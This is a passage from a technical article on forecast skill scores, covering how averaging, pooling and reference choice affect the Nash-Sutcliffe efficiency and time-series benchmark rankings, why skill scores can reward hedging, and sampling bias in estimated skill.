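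Even when the units match, averaging and summing can favour different forecasts. Averaging the NSE gives each river's squared errors a weight inversely proportional to the spread of its flow. Tyralis and Papacharalampous calculated these weights for 20 years of daily flow on ten French rivers. The river with the smallest spread had a weight of 0.54, so an error there counted for more than errors of the same size on all nine other rivers combined. They then scored two forecasts, each of which used a single sequence of daily flows for all ten rivers:

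| Sequence used for every river | Total squared error, average per river | Average NSE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ten rivers each day | 8,430 | −0.09 |
| Average weighted towards rivers with little spread | 12,042 | 0.36 |

The comparison shows how much the two rules can differ. The weighted sequence has 43% more squared error but a much better average NSE, so a forecaster judged by average NSE has a reason to favour the steadiest rivers. The comparison does not measure real forecasting ability, because both sequences come from the same flows that they are scored on.

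### Why people report medians

Squared-error skill has no lower limit, so one bad site can outweigh many good ones in an average. If a model has a skill of 0.8 at 99 sites and −100 at one, its average skill is −0.21. A score as low as −100 does not necessarily mean the model failed seriously at that site, just as the NSE of −30 on the spring-fed stream did not.

The median skill in this example is 0.8, which describes nearly all the sites correctly. This is why hydrologists often report a median NSE when they test a model on hundreds of rivers. The geometric mean, 0.79, is also fairly resistant to the bad site. Summing the losses often works too, since a very negative skill usually comes from a small reference loss, which has little weight in the sum.

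The median ignores how bad the bad sites are. It would still be 0.8 if 49 of the 100 sites had a skill of −100. Reporting the share of sites with negative skill along with the median would reveal this problem. The median can also mislead when comparing two models. If one model has skills of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three sites, and a second has 0.45, 0.75 and 0.1 at the same sites, the second has the lower median (0.45 against 0.5) although it is better by 0.25 at two of the three sites. Taking the median of the site-by-site differences would reveal this.

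### When the reference changes the ranking

On a single test set, switching to another reference never changes the order of the models. This is no longer true of average skill over several sites. Suppose that two models and two possible references have these losses:

| Forecast | Loss at site 1 | Loss at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 |
| Reference P | 2 | 4 |
| Reference Q | 8 | 4 |

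Model A has the higher average skill against P, and model B has the higher average skill against Q:

| Summary | A against P | B against P | A against Q | B against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Skill from summed losses | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One minus the geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Reference Q is much worse than P at site 1. Dividing by Q's large loss there shrinks both models' loss ratios and therefore model A's advantage at that site. The difference between the models at site 2 then determines which has the better average skill score.

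The geometric mean of the loss ratios ranks models the same way whichever reference is used. It equals the geometric mean of the model's losses divided by that of the reference's losses, and this divisor is the same for every model. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) gives this robustness as the reason for using the geometric mean, citing a 1986 paper by Fleming and Wallace. Summed losses have the same advantage, since their ranking depends only on each model's total loss.

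The geometric mean also ranks models in the same order whether the loss is MSE or root mean squared error, because taking the square root of every loss ratio takes the square root of their geometric mean. Switching between the two losses can reverse the ranking by average skill, as it did for the model with MSE loss ratios of 0 and 1 and the model with 0.49 on both test sets.

But the same pair of models shows a weakness of the geometric mean. A loss ratio of 0 makes the whole product 0, so the first model would get a perfect score of 1 although it only equals the reference on the second test set. More generally, a halved loss at one site cancels a doubled loss at another, whatever their sizes. If a model reduces a loss of 2 to 1 and raises a loss of 100 to 200, its geometric score is 0, although the total loss has almost doubled. This is acceptable when the sites have nothing in common except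 the test, but the sum of the losses is better for someone who bears the consequences of the errors.

### How pooling creates skill

Another option is to pool the forecasts and observations from all sites and calculate a single NSE. This can give a high score to a model that has no skill at any site.

Suppose that two groups of observations are the same size and each has a variance of 1. Their means are 0 and 10. A model has an MSE of 1 in each group, so its NSE is 0 in both. The model might simply forecast 0 for everything in the first group and 10 for everything in the second. In the pooled data, the overall mean is 5, and each group's mean is 5 away from it. The pooled variance is the average variance within the groups plus the average squared distance of their means from the overall mean:

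1 + 5² = 26

The MSE is still 1, so the pooled NSE is 1 − 1/26 = 0.96. The score is high because the reference has become much worse, not because the forecasts have improved. The reference is now 5 for everything, which is typical of neither group. If the reference were each group's own mean, the pooled skill would be 0.

*The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in river flow. In its opening example, a hydrologist gets an NSE of 0.77 for one period and 0.75 for a large flood that follows it. The NSE for the whole record is 0.80, higher than either period's score.

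The overall NSE can be higher than the NSE of every part, but it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Let m be that lowest NSE. In each part, the sum of squared errors is at most 1 − m times the sum of squared deviations from that part's mean, so the same limit holds when both sums are added across the parts. Pooling leaves the squared errors unchanged and cannot reduce the sum of squared deviations, which now includes the differences between the parts' means. The overall NSE is therefore at least m. It has no upper limit below 1, because moving the parts' means further apart while the errors stay the same can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

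To find out when the effect is largest, Klotz and colleagues took the flow record of one US stream, added noise to it, and adjusted the result to give the NSE values they had chosen for low flows and high flows. They held the low-flow NSE at 0.5 and varied the high-flow NSE and the share of days with low flow. The overall NSE exceeded the NSE of both parts by the most when the two parts had equal scores and 90% of the days had low flow. In that case, the mean of the few high flows is very far from the mean of the low flows.

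The higher pooled score is deserved only to the extent that the groups are hard to tell apart. Pooling a large river with a small brook raises the NSE for predicting an obvious difference, and so does pooling summer with winter. But Klotz and colleagues split their record by observed flow, and nobody knows in advance which days will bring high water. A model that predicts high flow on those days and low flow on the others is useful, even if it cannot rank the floods by size. Only the pooled score reflects this skill.

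The MSE of a whole record, unlike its NSE, is a weighted average of the MSEs of its parts, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. The same is true of other average losses, such as the average continuous ranked probability score. A skill score can fall outside the range of its parts' scores only because it divides by a reference loss that changes with the data. Klotz and colleagues note that the Kling-Gupta efficiency behaves much like the NSE, and that random splits are less affected because their parts have similar means.

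They also tried a version of the NSE that always divides by the variance of one fixed period, normally the period used to train the model. They call it the low-effort NSE, or LENSE. It is the MSE on a different scale, so the score for the whole record lies between the scores for the parts. They applied both measures to a neural network's simulations of 531 US river basins. In one dry basin, the network's NSE for the whole test period was above 0.7, but it was negative in four individual years and below −0.5 in two of them. The NSE was low in those years because the flow varied so little that its mean was extremely hard to beat, not because the network had broken down. The LENSE was more stable. In the year with the worst LENSE, about −0.5, the network's errors were largest, but the NSE was still positive because the flow varied a great deal.

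The fixed divisor makes the LENSE well suited to comparing years on one river. However, a score of zero no longer means that the model did only as well as predicting that year's mean. Each river also still has its own divisor, so the LENSE doesn't make rivers comparable. Klotz and colleagues offer it as an aid to thinking and do not want it to replace the NSE.

Thomas Hamill and Josip Juras described the same problem in weather verification in 2006. In one of their artificial examples, the forecasts were random draws from the climates of two places. The pooled forecasts appeared to have skill, and the apparent skill grew as the two climates were made more different.

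The same effect occurs with the Brier score. Suppose it rains on 10% of days at one station and on 90% at another. A forecaster picks "rain" or "no rain" at random each day, choosing "rain" 10% of the time at the first station and 90% of the time at the second. At either station, the forecast is wrong with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is also its expected Brier score. Over both stations, it rains on half the days, so a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 and the random forecasts have a pooled skill of 1 − 0.18/0.25 = 0.28. Against a forecast of each station's own rain frequency, which has an expected score of 0.09, their skill is −1. Meteorologists can avoid this problem by using a separate climatology for each place and time of year, even if they then add up the losses over all places and times.

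### Can scores from different rivers be compared?

A change in the variance can also raise the NSE without changing the size of the errors. Chen (2026) demonstrates this in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between RMSE and NSE Across Evaluation Scenarios* with a neural network that predicts water speed in a Taiwanese mountain stream. On the original test data, the network had a root mean squared error of 0.047 metres per second and an NSE of 0.519. Chen then added artificial test points that either varied more than the originals or clustered around a different mean. The root mean squared error stayed the same, but the NSE rose to 0.619. With the MSE unchanged, this rise requires only a 26% increase in the variance, because (1 − 0.519)/(1 − 0.619) = 0.481/0.381 = 1.26.

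Because the extra points were invented, the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does. But Chen had already seen the problem in real data. One model had a lower NSE and a higher root mean squared error than another. When Chen scored it on a longer record that included new observations from later months, its NSE rose above the other model's original NSE, although its root mean squared error was still higher. This can't happen when both models are scored on the same data, because the two measures then always rank models in the same order. Chen also lists changing units as a way to inflate the NSE, which is wrong if the forecasts are converted too.

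Williams wants hydrologists to replace the NSE and the KGE with the root mean squared error and the mean absolute error because of such problems. The evidence comes from daily flow forecasts for river basins across the contiguous United States. According to Tyralis and Papacharalampous, the NSE varied widely between sites even when the models had similar MSEs, so Williams opposes comparing NSE values across sites.

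The NSE's formula implies that it can vary in this way. The data show that real rivers differ enough in variance for this to matter, which supports Duc and Sawada's warning about comparing scores between flow regimes. The data don't show that a plain error would be a better basis for the comparison.

Clark and colleagues reply that it would not be, because plain errors also mix accuracy with the variability of the flow. This objection needs no new data, as a simple example shows:

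| River | Variance of the flow | MSE | Root mean squared error | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variable, first model | 400 | 100 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Variable, second model | 400 | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |

The first model on the variable river removes the same share of the variance as the model on the steady river, but its root mean squared error is ten times larger. The second model removes 99% of the variance and still has twice the error of the model on the steady river. Ranking these results by root mean squared error would put the steady river first, mainly because that river varies less. The same objection applies to Chen's claim that the characteristics of the test data cannot distort the root mean squared error, since a dry, uneventful year can lower it without any improvement in the model.

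Williams is right that the NSE does not isolate accuracy, and Clark and colleagues are right that the proposed replacement doesn't either. The two measures suit different purposes. A reservoir operator who can tolerate an error of 5 cubic metres per second needs the error in those units and doesn't need the variance. A researcher who wants to know where a model captures most of the variation needs the ratio of error to variance. To learn where the model itself is weak, the researcher must also know what was achievable on each river, which neither measure provides. Low scores on steady rivers are especially hard to interpret because, as Klotz and colleagues warn, they may reflect a strong reference rather than a failure of the model.

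Clark and colleagues also argue that the NSE and KGE support standardised tests in which researchers can compare models consistently. This is convincing for averaging across rivers. If every model runs on the same rivers, the NSE and the MSE rank the models identically on each river, so hydrologists don't need a skill score until they combine results from different rivers. A sum of squared errors across rivers would mostly reflect the largest and most variable ones, while an average or median NSE would not. However, any agreed ratio would also avoid this problem, including one with seasonal climatology as the reference. The argument supports a common relative measure, and the main advantage of the NSE in that role is that so many published results already use it.

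Their remaining objection is that Williams pays too little attention to earlier research on model evaluation. That may weaken the case for the recommendations, but it does not affect whether the NSE depends on the variability of the flow.

### Skill scores in time-series benchmarks

Developers of general forecasting models face an even harder version of this problem, because they test one model on electricity demand, shop sales, hospital visits and web traffic, whose errors have no common unit. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 such tasks from 96 datasets in seven fields. Its reference forecast, Seasonal Naive, repeats the latest seasonal cycle. For daily sales with a weekly pattern, it forecasts that next Monday's sales will equal last Monday's.

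On each task, a model makes forecasts from up to 20 different starting dates, and the benchmark averages its loss over them. For single-number forecasts, the loss is the mean absolute scaled error, with the average change from one season to the next in the past data as the divisor. For probability forecasts, it is a similarly scaled loss for nine quantiles, from the 10% level to the 90% level. The benchmark divides the model's loss on each task by that of Seasonal Naive. It then replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100, which is called clipping. If c₁ to c_R are the clipped ratios for R tasks, the skill score is

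S = 1 − (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_R)^(1/R)

This score is one minus the geometric mean of the loss ratios. Shchur and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean, because the ranking does not depend on the reference, and because loss ratios of ½ and 2 cancel out. They acknowledge that the ranking is independent of the reference only if no ratio needs clipping. They give the range of the score as minus infinity to 1, but clipping limits it to between −99 and 0.99, so even a model that forecast everything perfectly would score 0.99. Clipping also limits the effect of a ratio of 0. A model with ratios of 0 and 1 on two tasks would score 0.9 instead of 1, which is still very generous.

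The benchmark uses the geometric mean only across tasks. Within a task, which can contain many series, it takes an ordinary average of the scaled errors. A series that was steady in the past but becomes erratic during the test can therefore dominate its task's average, although it cannot dominate the overall benchmark score.

When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, it receives the reference's loss, and so a ratio of 1. This is convenient, but it penalizes a crash less than a forecast worse than the reference. A model with a ratio of 0.5 on 90 tasks that crashed on the other 10 would score 0.46. If it had instead forecast those 10 with twice the reference's loss, it would have scored 0.43. *PathFM* (2026) instead compares models only on the 94 tasks for which every model has a valid score on every measure.

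*fev-bench* also reports a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models in which a model has the lower loss. The win rate is easy to understand, but it counts small and large wins equally, and adding a model to the benchmark can change it. The skill score has neither problem, and it can also compare two models directly, using the same rule that converts a score to a different reference. If two models score 0.40 and 0.45 against Seasonal Naive and no ratio needs clipping, the second model has a skill of (0.45 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.08 against the first. Average skills cannot be converted this way, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages.

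To see whether such a lead depends on the choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculate the comparison. They do this 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This range matters because the gaps between leading models can be small. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a model built for tables of data, and not specially trained on time series, ranks sixth of 29 methods on *fev-bench*, 1.1 points ahead of an earlier version that was trained for time series.

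According to *PathFM*, the GIFT-Eval and TIME benchmarks also report the geometric mean of the loss ratios, but they do not subtract it from one, so lower values are better. *PathFM* takes the geometric mean over six measures as well as over the tasks, which is possible because every ratio has no units.

*EnergyBench* (2026), which scores day-ahead forecasts for European electricity markets as new data arrive, sums a model's errors on each series and divides by the sum of the reference's errors. Averaging daily ratios instead would be risky because the reference is sometimes almost exactly right by luck. For example, if the reference has errors of 10 and 0.1 on two days and the model has errors of 5 and 1, the daily ratios are 0.5 and 10. Their average is 5.25, which makes the model look much worse than the reference, but the ratio of the sums is 6/10.1 = 0.59. After computing a ratio for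 each series, *EnergyBench* combines them using the mean, median or geometric mean, which users can choose on its website.

*EnergyBench* uses the value from the same quarter-hour one week earlier as its reference. This works well for prices and demand, which have daily and weekly cycles, but last week's wind is a poor guide to tomorrow's. The *EnergyBench* documentation describes the reference as a common unit of comparison, not a measure of how difficult a series is to forecast. A higher skill for wind than for demand would therefore not mean that the model is better at forecasting wind.

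The choice of reference matters just as much when comparing scores between benchmarks. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the clipped score from *fev-bench* but replaces Seasonal Naive with a forecast that repeats the last observed value. This reference is usually much easier to beat on data with a strong daily or weekly cycle. If Seasonal Naive had a skill of 0.40 against the last value on some set of tasks, a model that scored 0.50 against the last value would score only 0.17 against Seasonal Naive.

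## Which forecast earns the best expected skill

A forecaster has to choose a forecast before knowing the outcomes, unlike someone who compares models afterwards. To minimize the expected Brier score or squared error, the forecaster should report the probability or mean they believe. Turning these losses into skill scores can change the best strategy, sometimes drastically.

On a single completed test set, the reference's loss is fixed, so dividing by it only changes the scale, and the skill score ranks forecasts exactly as the loss does. Before the outcomes are known, the reference's loss is uncertain and depends on the same outcomes as the model's loss. To maximise expected skill, a forecaster has to minimise the expected value of the ratio L̄/L̄ref, which is not the ratio of the two expected values. When the reference does well, the denominator is small and the model's errors count for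 more. The forecaster therefore has a reason to favour accuracy on those outcomes at the expense of the others.

### Skill computed one forecast at a time

The effect is largest when someone computes a skill score for each forecast separately and then averages the scores. Suppose that the reference always gives a storm a probability of 0.1, and that on a particular day the forecaster believes the probability is 0.3. If the forecaster reports p, the Brier loss ratio is (1 − p)²/0.81 if the storm comes and p²/0.01 if it does not. The expected loss ratio is

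0.3 × (1 − p)²/0.81 + 0.7 × p²/0.01 = 0.37(1 − p)² + 70p²

Its slope is −0.74(1 − p) + 140p, which is zero at p = 0.37/70.37, or about 0.005. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% therefore gets the best expected skill by reporting about 0.5%.

For any belief q and reference probability r, the same steps give

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × [r/(1 − r)]²

The forecaster should multiply the odds by the square of the reference's odds. With a reference of 0.1, that means dividing them by 81:

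| Belief | Best report | Expected skill of the honest report | Expected skill of the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | −5.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | −11.65 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −7.11 | 0 |

In the last row, a forecaster who is nearly sure of a storm gets the highest expected skill by repeating the reference forecast. Reporting the probability the forecaster actually believes is the best strategy only if the reference is 0.5, because the reference's loss is then 0.25 whether or not a storm occurs.

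These high skill scores do not reflect good forecasts. When the chance of a storm is 0.3, a report of 0.005 has an expected Brier score of 0.297, compared with 0.25 for the reference and 0.21 for the honest report of 0.3. Yet the average skill score is 0.63 for the report of 0.005, which is worse than the reference, and −5.48 for the honest report, which is better.

### Murphy's results and the effect of sample size

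In 1973 Murphy examined how much two versions of the Brier skill score encourage forecasters to hedge by reporting something other than what they believe. The individual skill score covers a single forecast, as in the storm example. The collective skill score covers a set of forecasts and divides their total loss by the reference's total loss. Murphy showed that neither is proper. The individual score can encourage considerable hedging, while the collective score generally encourages only a little and is approximately strictly proper for sets of 100 or more forecasts.

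The storm example shows how the incentive fades. Suppose that the forecaster believes in a 0.3 chance of a storm on each of K independent days, and that the reference is still 0.1. The best report for the collective score is then:

| Forecasts in the set | Best report | Gain in expected skill from hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.0002 |

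With one forecast, the denominator is 81 times larger if the storm comes than if it does not. With 100 forecasts, about 30 storms are likely, and one more storm raises the denominator by only about 3%. Because the denominator is then nearly constant, the best report is close to the forecaster's belief. The best report for ten forecasts, 0.15, is low partly because the reference is far from that belief. With a reference of 0.3, the best report would be 0.26.

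Gneiting and Raftery conclude that skill scores are usually improper even when the loss they are based on is proper, but that the benefit of hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They suggest that the same may hold for skill scores based on other proper losses. Tyralis and Papacharalampous report that Gneiting took a similar position in 2011. He described finding the best strategy under an averaged skill score as challenging, but argued that a score and its skill score rank forecasting methods in the same order, which suggests that consistency carries over to the skill score when the sample is large.

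Each skill score has to cover a large sample of forecasts. Averaging a million skill scores that each cover one forecast leaves the best report at 0.005, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This matters in hydrology and in forecasting benchmarks, where researchers often compute one skill score per series and average over many series. Adding more series makes the average more precise but does not remove the incentive.

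### Keeping the denominator fixed

Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* when the Brier skill score remains proper. If the reference probability π comes from other data and the denominator is the long-run Brier score of π, π(1 − π), then the denominator is constant and the forecaster gets the best expected skill by reporting their belief. If π is instead the frequency of the event in the test set, the denominator depends on the outcomes, and the score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

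A two-day test shows the problem with using the test set's own frequency as the reference. Suppose the forecaster believes each day has a 0.3 chance of a storm. The skill score is undefined if both days have storms or neither does, so the forecaster can ignore those cases. In the remaining cases there is exactly one storm, and it is equally likely to fall on either day. The best report is therefore 0.5 for each day, which has an expected skill of 0, compared with −0.16 for the honest report of 0.3.

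Taking the reference from other data does not by itself remove the incentive to hedge. In the storm example, the reference of 0.1 could have come from a long earlier record, and hedging would still have raised the expected score because the denominator was the reference's actual loss on the day. With a fixed denominator of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the expected scores are −1.33 for the honest report, −1.78 for the reference and −2.30 for the report of 0.005. These scores are in the right order, but the reference's expected score is no longer 0 because storms were more likely than the earlier record suggested.

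Another remedy is to report the difference L̄ref − L̄ instead of the ratio. The reference's loss is then an added term that the forecaster cannot influence, so the forecast with the highest expected difference is the one with the lowest expected loss. Murphy also identified standardised versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper, and considered them appropriate for measuring skill.

In 2004 S. J. Mason claimed that the ordinary Brier skill score was proper. Gneiting and Raftery replied that his argument relies on unjustified approximations, and Jolliffe and Stephenson also called the claim erroneous. Mason was trying to make the score equitable, which under Gandin and Murphy's principle means giving all constant and random forecasts the same level of skill. The Brier score is not equitable. If a storm comes on 30% of days, always forecasting 0.3 gives a long-run score of 0.21, while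 always forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25.

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no score can be both proper and equitable if it is an average of losses that each depend on only one forecast and its outcome. Let S₁(p) be the loss for a forecast of p when the event happens and S₀(p) the loss when it does not, with slopes S₁′ and S₀′. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected loss has its minimum where

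(1 − q)S₀′(p) + qS₁′(p) = 0

For a score to be proper, this minimum must be at p = q, so S₀′/S₁′ must equal −p/(1 − p), which changes with p. For a score to be equitable, every constant forecast must have the same long-run loss when the event's frequency is π, so S₀′/S₁′ must equal −π/(1 − π) for every p. The ratio cannot meet both conditions. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict extends to skill scores with denominators that depend on the data, but their proof does not cover these. They consider propriety more important than equitability, and the storm example supports them, because an inequitable score can rate one useless forecast somewhat above another, but an improper score can rank a useless forecast above a good one.

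This would matter even if every forecaster were honest. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way, whether or not anyone is trying to influence a forecaster's behaviour. A developer who tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest average single-forecast skill may unintentionally select a model that hedges.

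### What the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency rewards

Murphy's 1973 paper called the sum of several skill scores the total skill score and left open which forecast is best for it. Tyralis and Papacharalampous answer this for the NSE in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*. Their answer also covers the average NSE that hydrologists report, because averaging the NSE over series ranks models in the same order as summing it.

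They start from one minus the NSE, which they call the Nash-Sutcliffe loss, in the form given earlier: the sum of squared errors times a weight w. The weight is one divided by the series' spread, the sum of squared deviations from its own mean, so it depends on the observations but not on the forecasts. To find the best forecast for one time step, expand the expected value of its term:

E[w(z − Y)²] = z²E[w] − 2zE[wY] + E[wY²]

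This is a parabola in z with its lowest point at

z = E[wY]/E[w]

The best forecast is therefore a weighted mean, in which possible series with little variation get more weight. Tyralis and Papacharalampous call the sequence of these weighted means the Nash-Sutcliffe functional. They prove that the Nash-Sutcliffe loss is strictly consistent for it, provided that constant series have zero probability and the averages involving w are finite.

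The step from a weighted loss to a weighted mean is a case of a theorem by Gneiting. Multiplying a loss by a weight that depends only on the outcome has the same effect on the best forecast as multiplying each outcome's probability by that weight. Squared percentage error, for example, is squared error with a weight of 1/y². If the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 are equally likely, the mean is 10, but the best forecast under squared percentage error is 1.48. The best report of 0.005 for the storm also follows from the theorem, because dividing by the reference's loss gives a day without a storm 81 times the weight of a day with one.

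Suppose a river's next three days are equally likely to be dry, with flows of 1, 2 and 3, or wet, with flows of 4, 10 and 16. The spread is 2 in the dry case and 72 in the wet case, so the dry case has 36 times the weight.

| Forecast | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Expected MSE | Expected NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 20.2 | −14.5 |
| Weighted mean | 1.08 | 2.22 | 3.35 | 38.2 | −0.64 |

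The forecaster with the best expected NSE almost ignores the wet case, even though it is as likely as the dry one. This nearly doubles the expected squared error. Both forecasts have a negative expected NSE because the reference is the mean of the three days that actually occur, which is either 2 or 10.

### When the weighted mean equals the ordinary mean

Subtracting the ordinary mean from the weighted mean gives

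E[wY]/E[w] − E[Y] = Cov(w, Y)/E[w]

where Cov is the covariance. The two means are therefore equal at a given time step only if the weight is uncorrelated with the flow. On most rivers, high flow and large variation tend to occur together, so high flow goes with a low weight. The covariance is then negative, and the NSE rewards forecasts that are below the expected flow.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that the means are equal if every possible series is as likely as its mirror image around a constant level c. A series and its mirror image have the same spread, and so the same weight, and at each time step they average to c. A series of more than three independent observations from one normal distribution meets this condition. River flow doesn't meet it because its distribution is skewed.

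The difference can also disappear as series become longer, if the variance within a series approaches the same value whichever series occurs. All the weights are then nearly equal, and the Nash-Sutcliffe loss approaches the MSE divided by that common variance. This happens for independent draws from many distributions with finite variance, and for many series in which the influence of past values fades. The two kinds of mean can still differ at individual time steps. Tyralis and Papacharalampous construct a series with ever larger and rarer spikes, in which the two means agree overall but not at the latest spike.

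Longer series do not help if the series differ permanently in variance. Suppose every series is a long run of independent normal values, but half of the series have a low variance and half a high one. The weights then stay unequal however long the series are. If both groups have the same mean, the weighted mean still equals the ordinary one, but the two losses penalise errors differently. If the groups have different means, the best forecasts differ too. In the three-day river example, longer records would solve the problem if each contained many dry and wet spells in stable proportions, but not if some rivers were always dry and others always wet.

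### Simulations and French rivers

Tyralis and Papacharalampous tested the theory on 10,000 simulated series of 100 values each, in five settings. For each setting, they calculated the ordinary mean and the weighted mean across all the series at every time step, then used each sequence of means as the forecast for every series. The table shows their average losses converted to average NSE.

| Setting | Average NSE, ordinary mean | Average NSE, weighted mean | Extra squared error of the weighted mean |
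|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal values, same mean throughout | −0.01 | −0.01 | none |
| Independent log-normal values, same mean throughout | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.1% |
| Independent normal values, mean varies over time | 0.23 | 0.23 | under 0.01% |
| Dependent normal values, mean varies over time | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.01% |
| Dependent log-normal values, mean varies over time | −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.6% |

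A log-normal variable has a normally distributed logarithm, which gives it a long upper tail like that of river flow. In the normal settings, series of 100 values are long enough to have similar spreads, so the choice of mean makes almost no difference. In the last setting, the ordinary mean has the lower squared error, but its NSE of −0.23 makes it look much worse than each series' own mean. The second forecast has 0.6% more squared error but a positive NSE, so a reader who saw only the two NSE values would think the second forecast was much more accurate.

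The difference is larger for the two sequences from ten French rivers described earlier, which had average Nash-Sutcliffe losses of 1.09 (plain average) and 0.64 (weighted average). The weighted sequence was lower on 98% of days. Its mean was 0.81 mm a day, compared with 1.28 mm for the plain average, so a planner who used it to estimate the average flow of the ten rivers would underestimate that flow by 37%. Even long records, here 7,303 days in each series, do not remove the difference when the rivers are so unlike one another.

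Tyralis and Papacharalampous also ran a forecasting test on the same rivers. Their model predicts each day's flow from the flow on the previous two days and a smooth yearly cycle. Its five parameters have the same values for all ten rivers. They fitted the model to the data up to the end of 2008, once by minimising squared error and once by minimising the average Nash-Sutcliffe loss, and then tested both versions on the next ten years.

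| Measure | Trained on squared error | Trained on Nash-Sutcliffe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per river, training | 1,446 | 1,474 |
| Squared error per river, test | 983.4 | 984.3 |
| Average Nash-Sutcliffe loss, training | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| Average Nash-Sutcliffe loss, test | 0.102 | 0.094 |

Each version did better on the loss it was trained on. In the test period, training on the Nash-Sutcliffe loss reduced that loss by 7.92%, while training on squared error reduced squared error by only 0.09%. The average NSE rose only slightly, from about 0.898 to 0.906, because yesterday's flow already predicts today's very well.

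Tyralis and Papacharalampous attribute the gap to a model that is too simple for such different rivers. No single set of five parameters suits them all, so the fit is a compromise, and the weights determine which rivers it favours. A model that could adapt to each river would need less compromise. The test covers only ten rivers and one division of the record, so the 7.92% is an illustration, not an estimate of what other modellers should expect. On these data, the version trained for the NSE was almost no worse in squared error on new data.

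### Choosing a loss for training and evaluation

For a model of a single river, training on the NSE and training on squared error give the same result. The training observations are known, so the weight is constant and doesn't affect which parameters are best. The choice matters when one model is trained on many rivers, or on many years that each have their own NSE.

In that case, the choice should depend on the user's purpose. Someone who needs the expected flow, for instance to plan a water supply, should train and compare models with squared error, and can still report each river's NSE to show how much of its variation the model explains. Someone who wants the highest average NSE should train on the Nash-Sutcliffe loss and accept that the model will estimate a weighted mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous explain in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* that fitting a regression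 model recovers the intended quantity in the long run only if the training loss is consistent for that quantity. Modellers add a constant to the denominator to protect against nearly constant series, but this makes the weights less unequal and so again changes the quantity the model estimates.

The choice matters most for short series with lopsided distributions and for models that are too simple for the data. It matters little for long series with similar spreads if the model is adequate. Even losses with the same target can rank imperfect models differently. Tyralis and Papacharalampous, following the econometrician Andrew Patton, therefore recommend telling forecasters in advance both the quantity to predict and the exact loss.

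Dividing by a number fixed before the test puts rivers on a common scale without changing which forecast is best. The low-effort NSE of Klotz and colleagues divides by the variance of the training period. Once that period is over, each river's weight is a known constant, so the best forecast for each river is again its expected flow. The weights still determine which rivers an imperfect model fits best, but shifting a forecast toward the flows of a low-variance year no longer raises the expected score.

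For probability forecasts, the corresponding rule is to add up the losses before dividing, preferably over at least 100 forecasts, and never to average skill scores for single forecasts. Even 100 forecasts may be too few if the event is very rare or the outcomes depend strongly on one another, because the reference's total loss can still vary a lot. For example, if an event happens on 1% of days, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent days will contain no events.

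## Sampling error and bias in estimated skill

A skill score computed on a test set estimates the model's long-run score. The estimate has sampling error, because a different set of days would have given a different score. It can also be biased, meaning too low or too high on average over many test sets of the same size.

### Why a ratio of averages is biased

The average loss over a test set is an unbiased estimate of the long-run loss for both the model and the reference, but the ratio of the two averages is usually a biased estimate of the ratio of the long-run losses. Suppose a reference has a long-run loss of 2, but its average over a short test is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The model's average is always 2, so its true skill is 0. When the reference's average is 1, the estimated skill is 1 − 2/1 = −1. When it is 3, the estimate is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The mean of these estimates is −0.33,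 because an unusually low reference loss lowers the score by more than an equally unusual high one raises it.

If A and B are the long-run losses of the model and the reference, a standard approximation for the bias is

bias of skill ≈ −(A/B) × [Var(L̄ref)/B² − Cov(L̄, L̄ref)/(AB)]

The variance term lowers the estimated skill. The covariance term raises it if the model and the reference tend to do badly on the same test sets, and can outweigh the variance term. Both terms shrink as the test set grows.

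Wheatcroft works out the exact bias for two equally good forecasting systems. Each system's forecast is the outcome plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the errors are independent, the expected loss ratio is the model's expected MSE, which is 1, times the expected value of one divided by the reference's MSE. The expected reciprocal of a sum of N squared standard normal values is 1/(N − 2) when N is above 2, so the expected loss ratio is N/(N − 2). The expected skill is therefore

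1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

The loss ratio follows an F distribution, which also gives the standard deviation of the estimated skill:

| Forecasts (N) | Expected skill | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.25 | 0.97 |
| 20 | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.21 |

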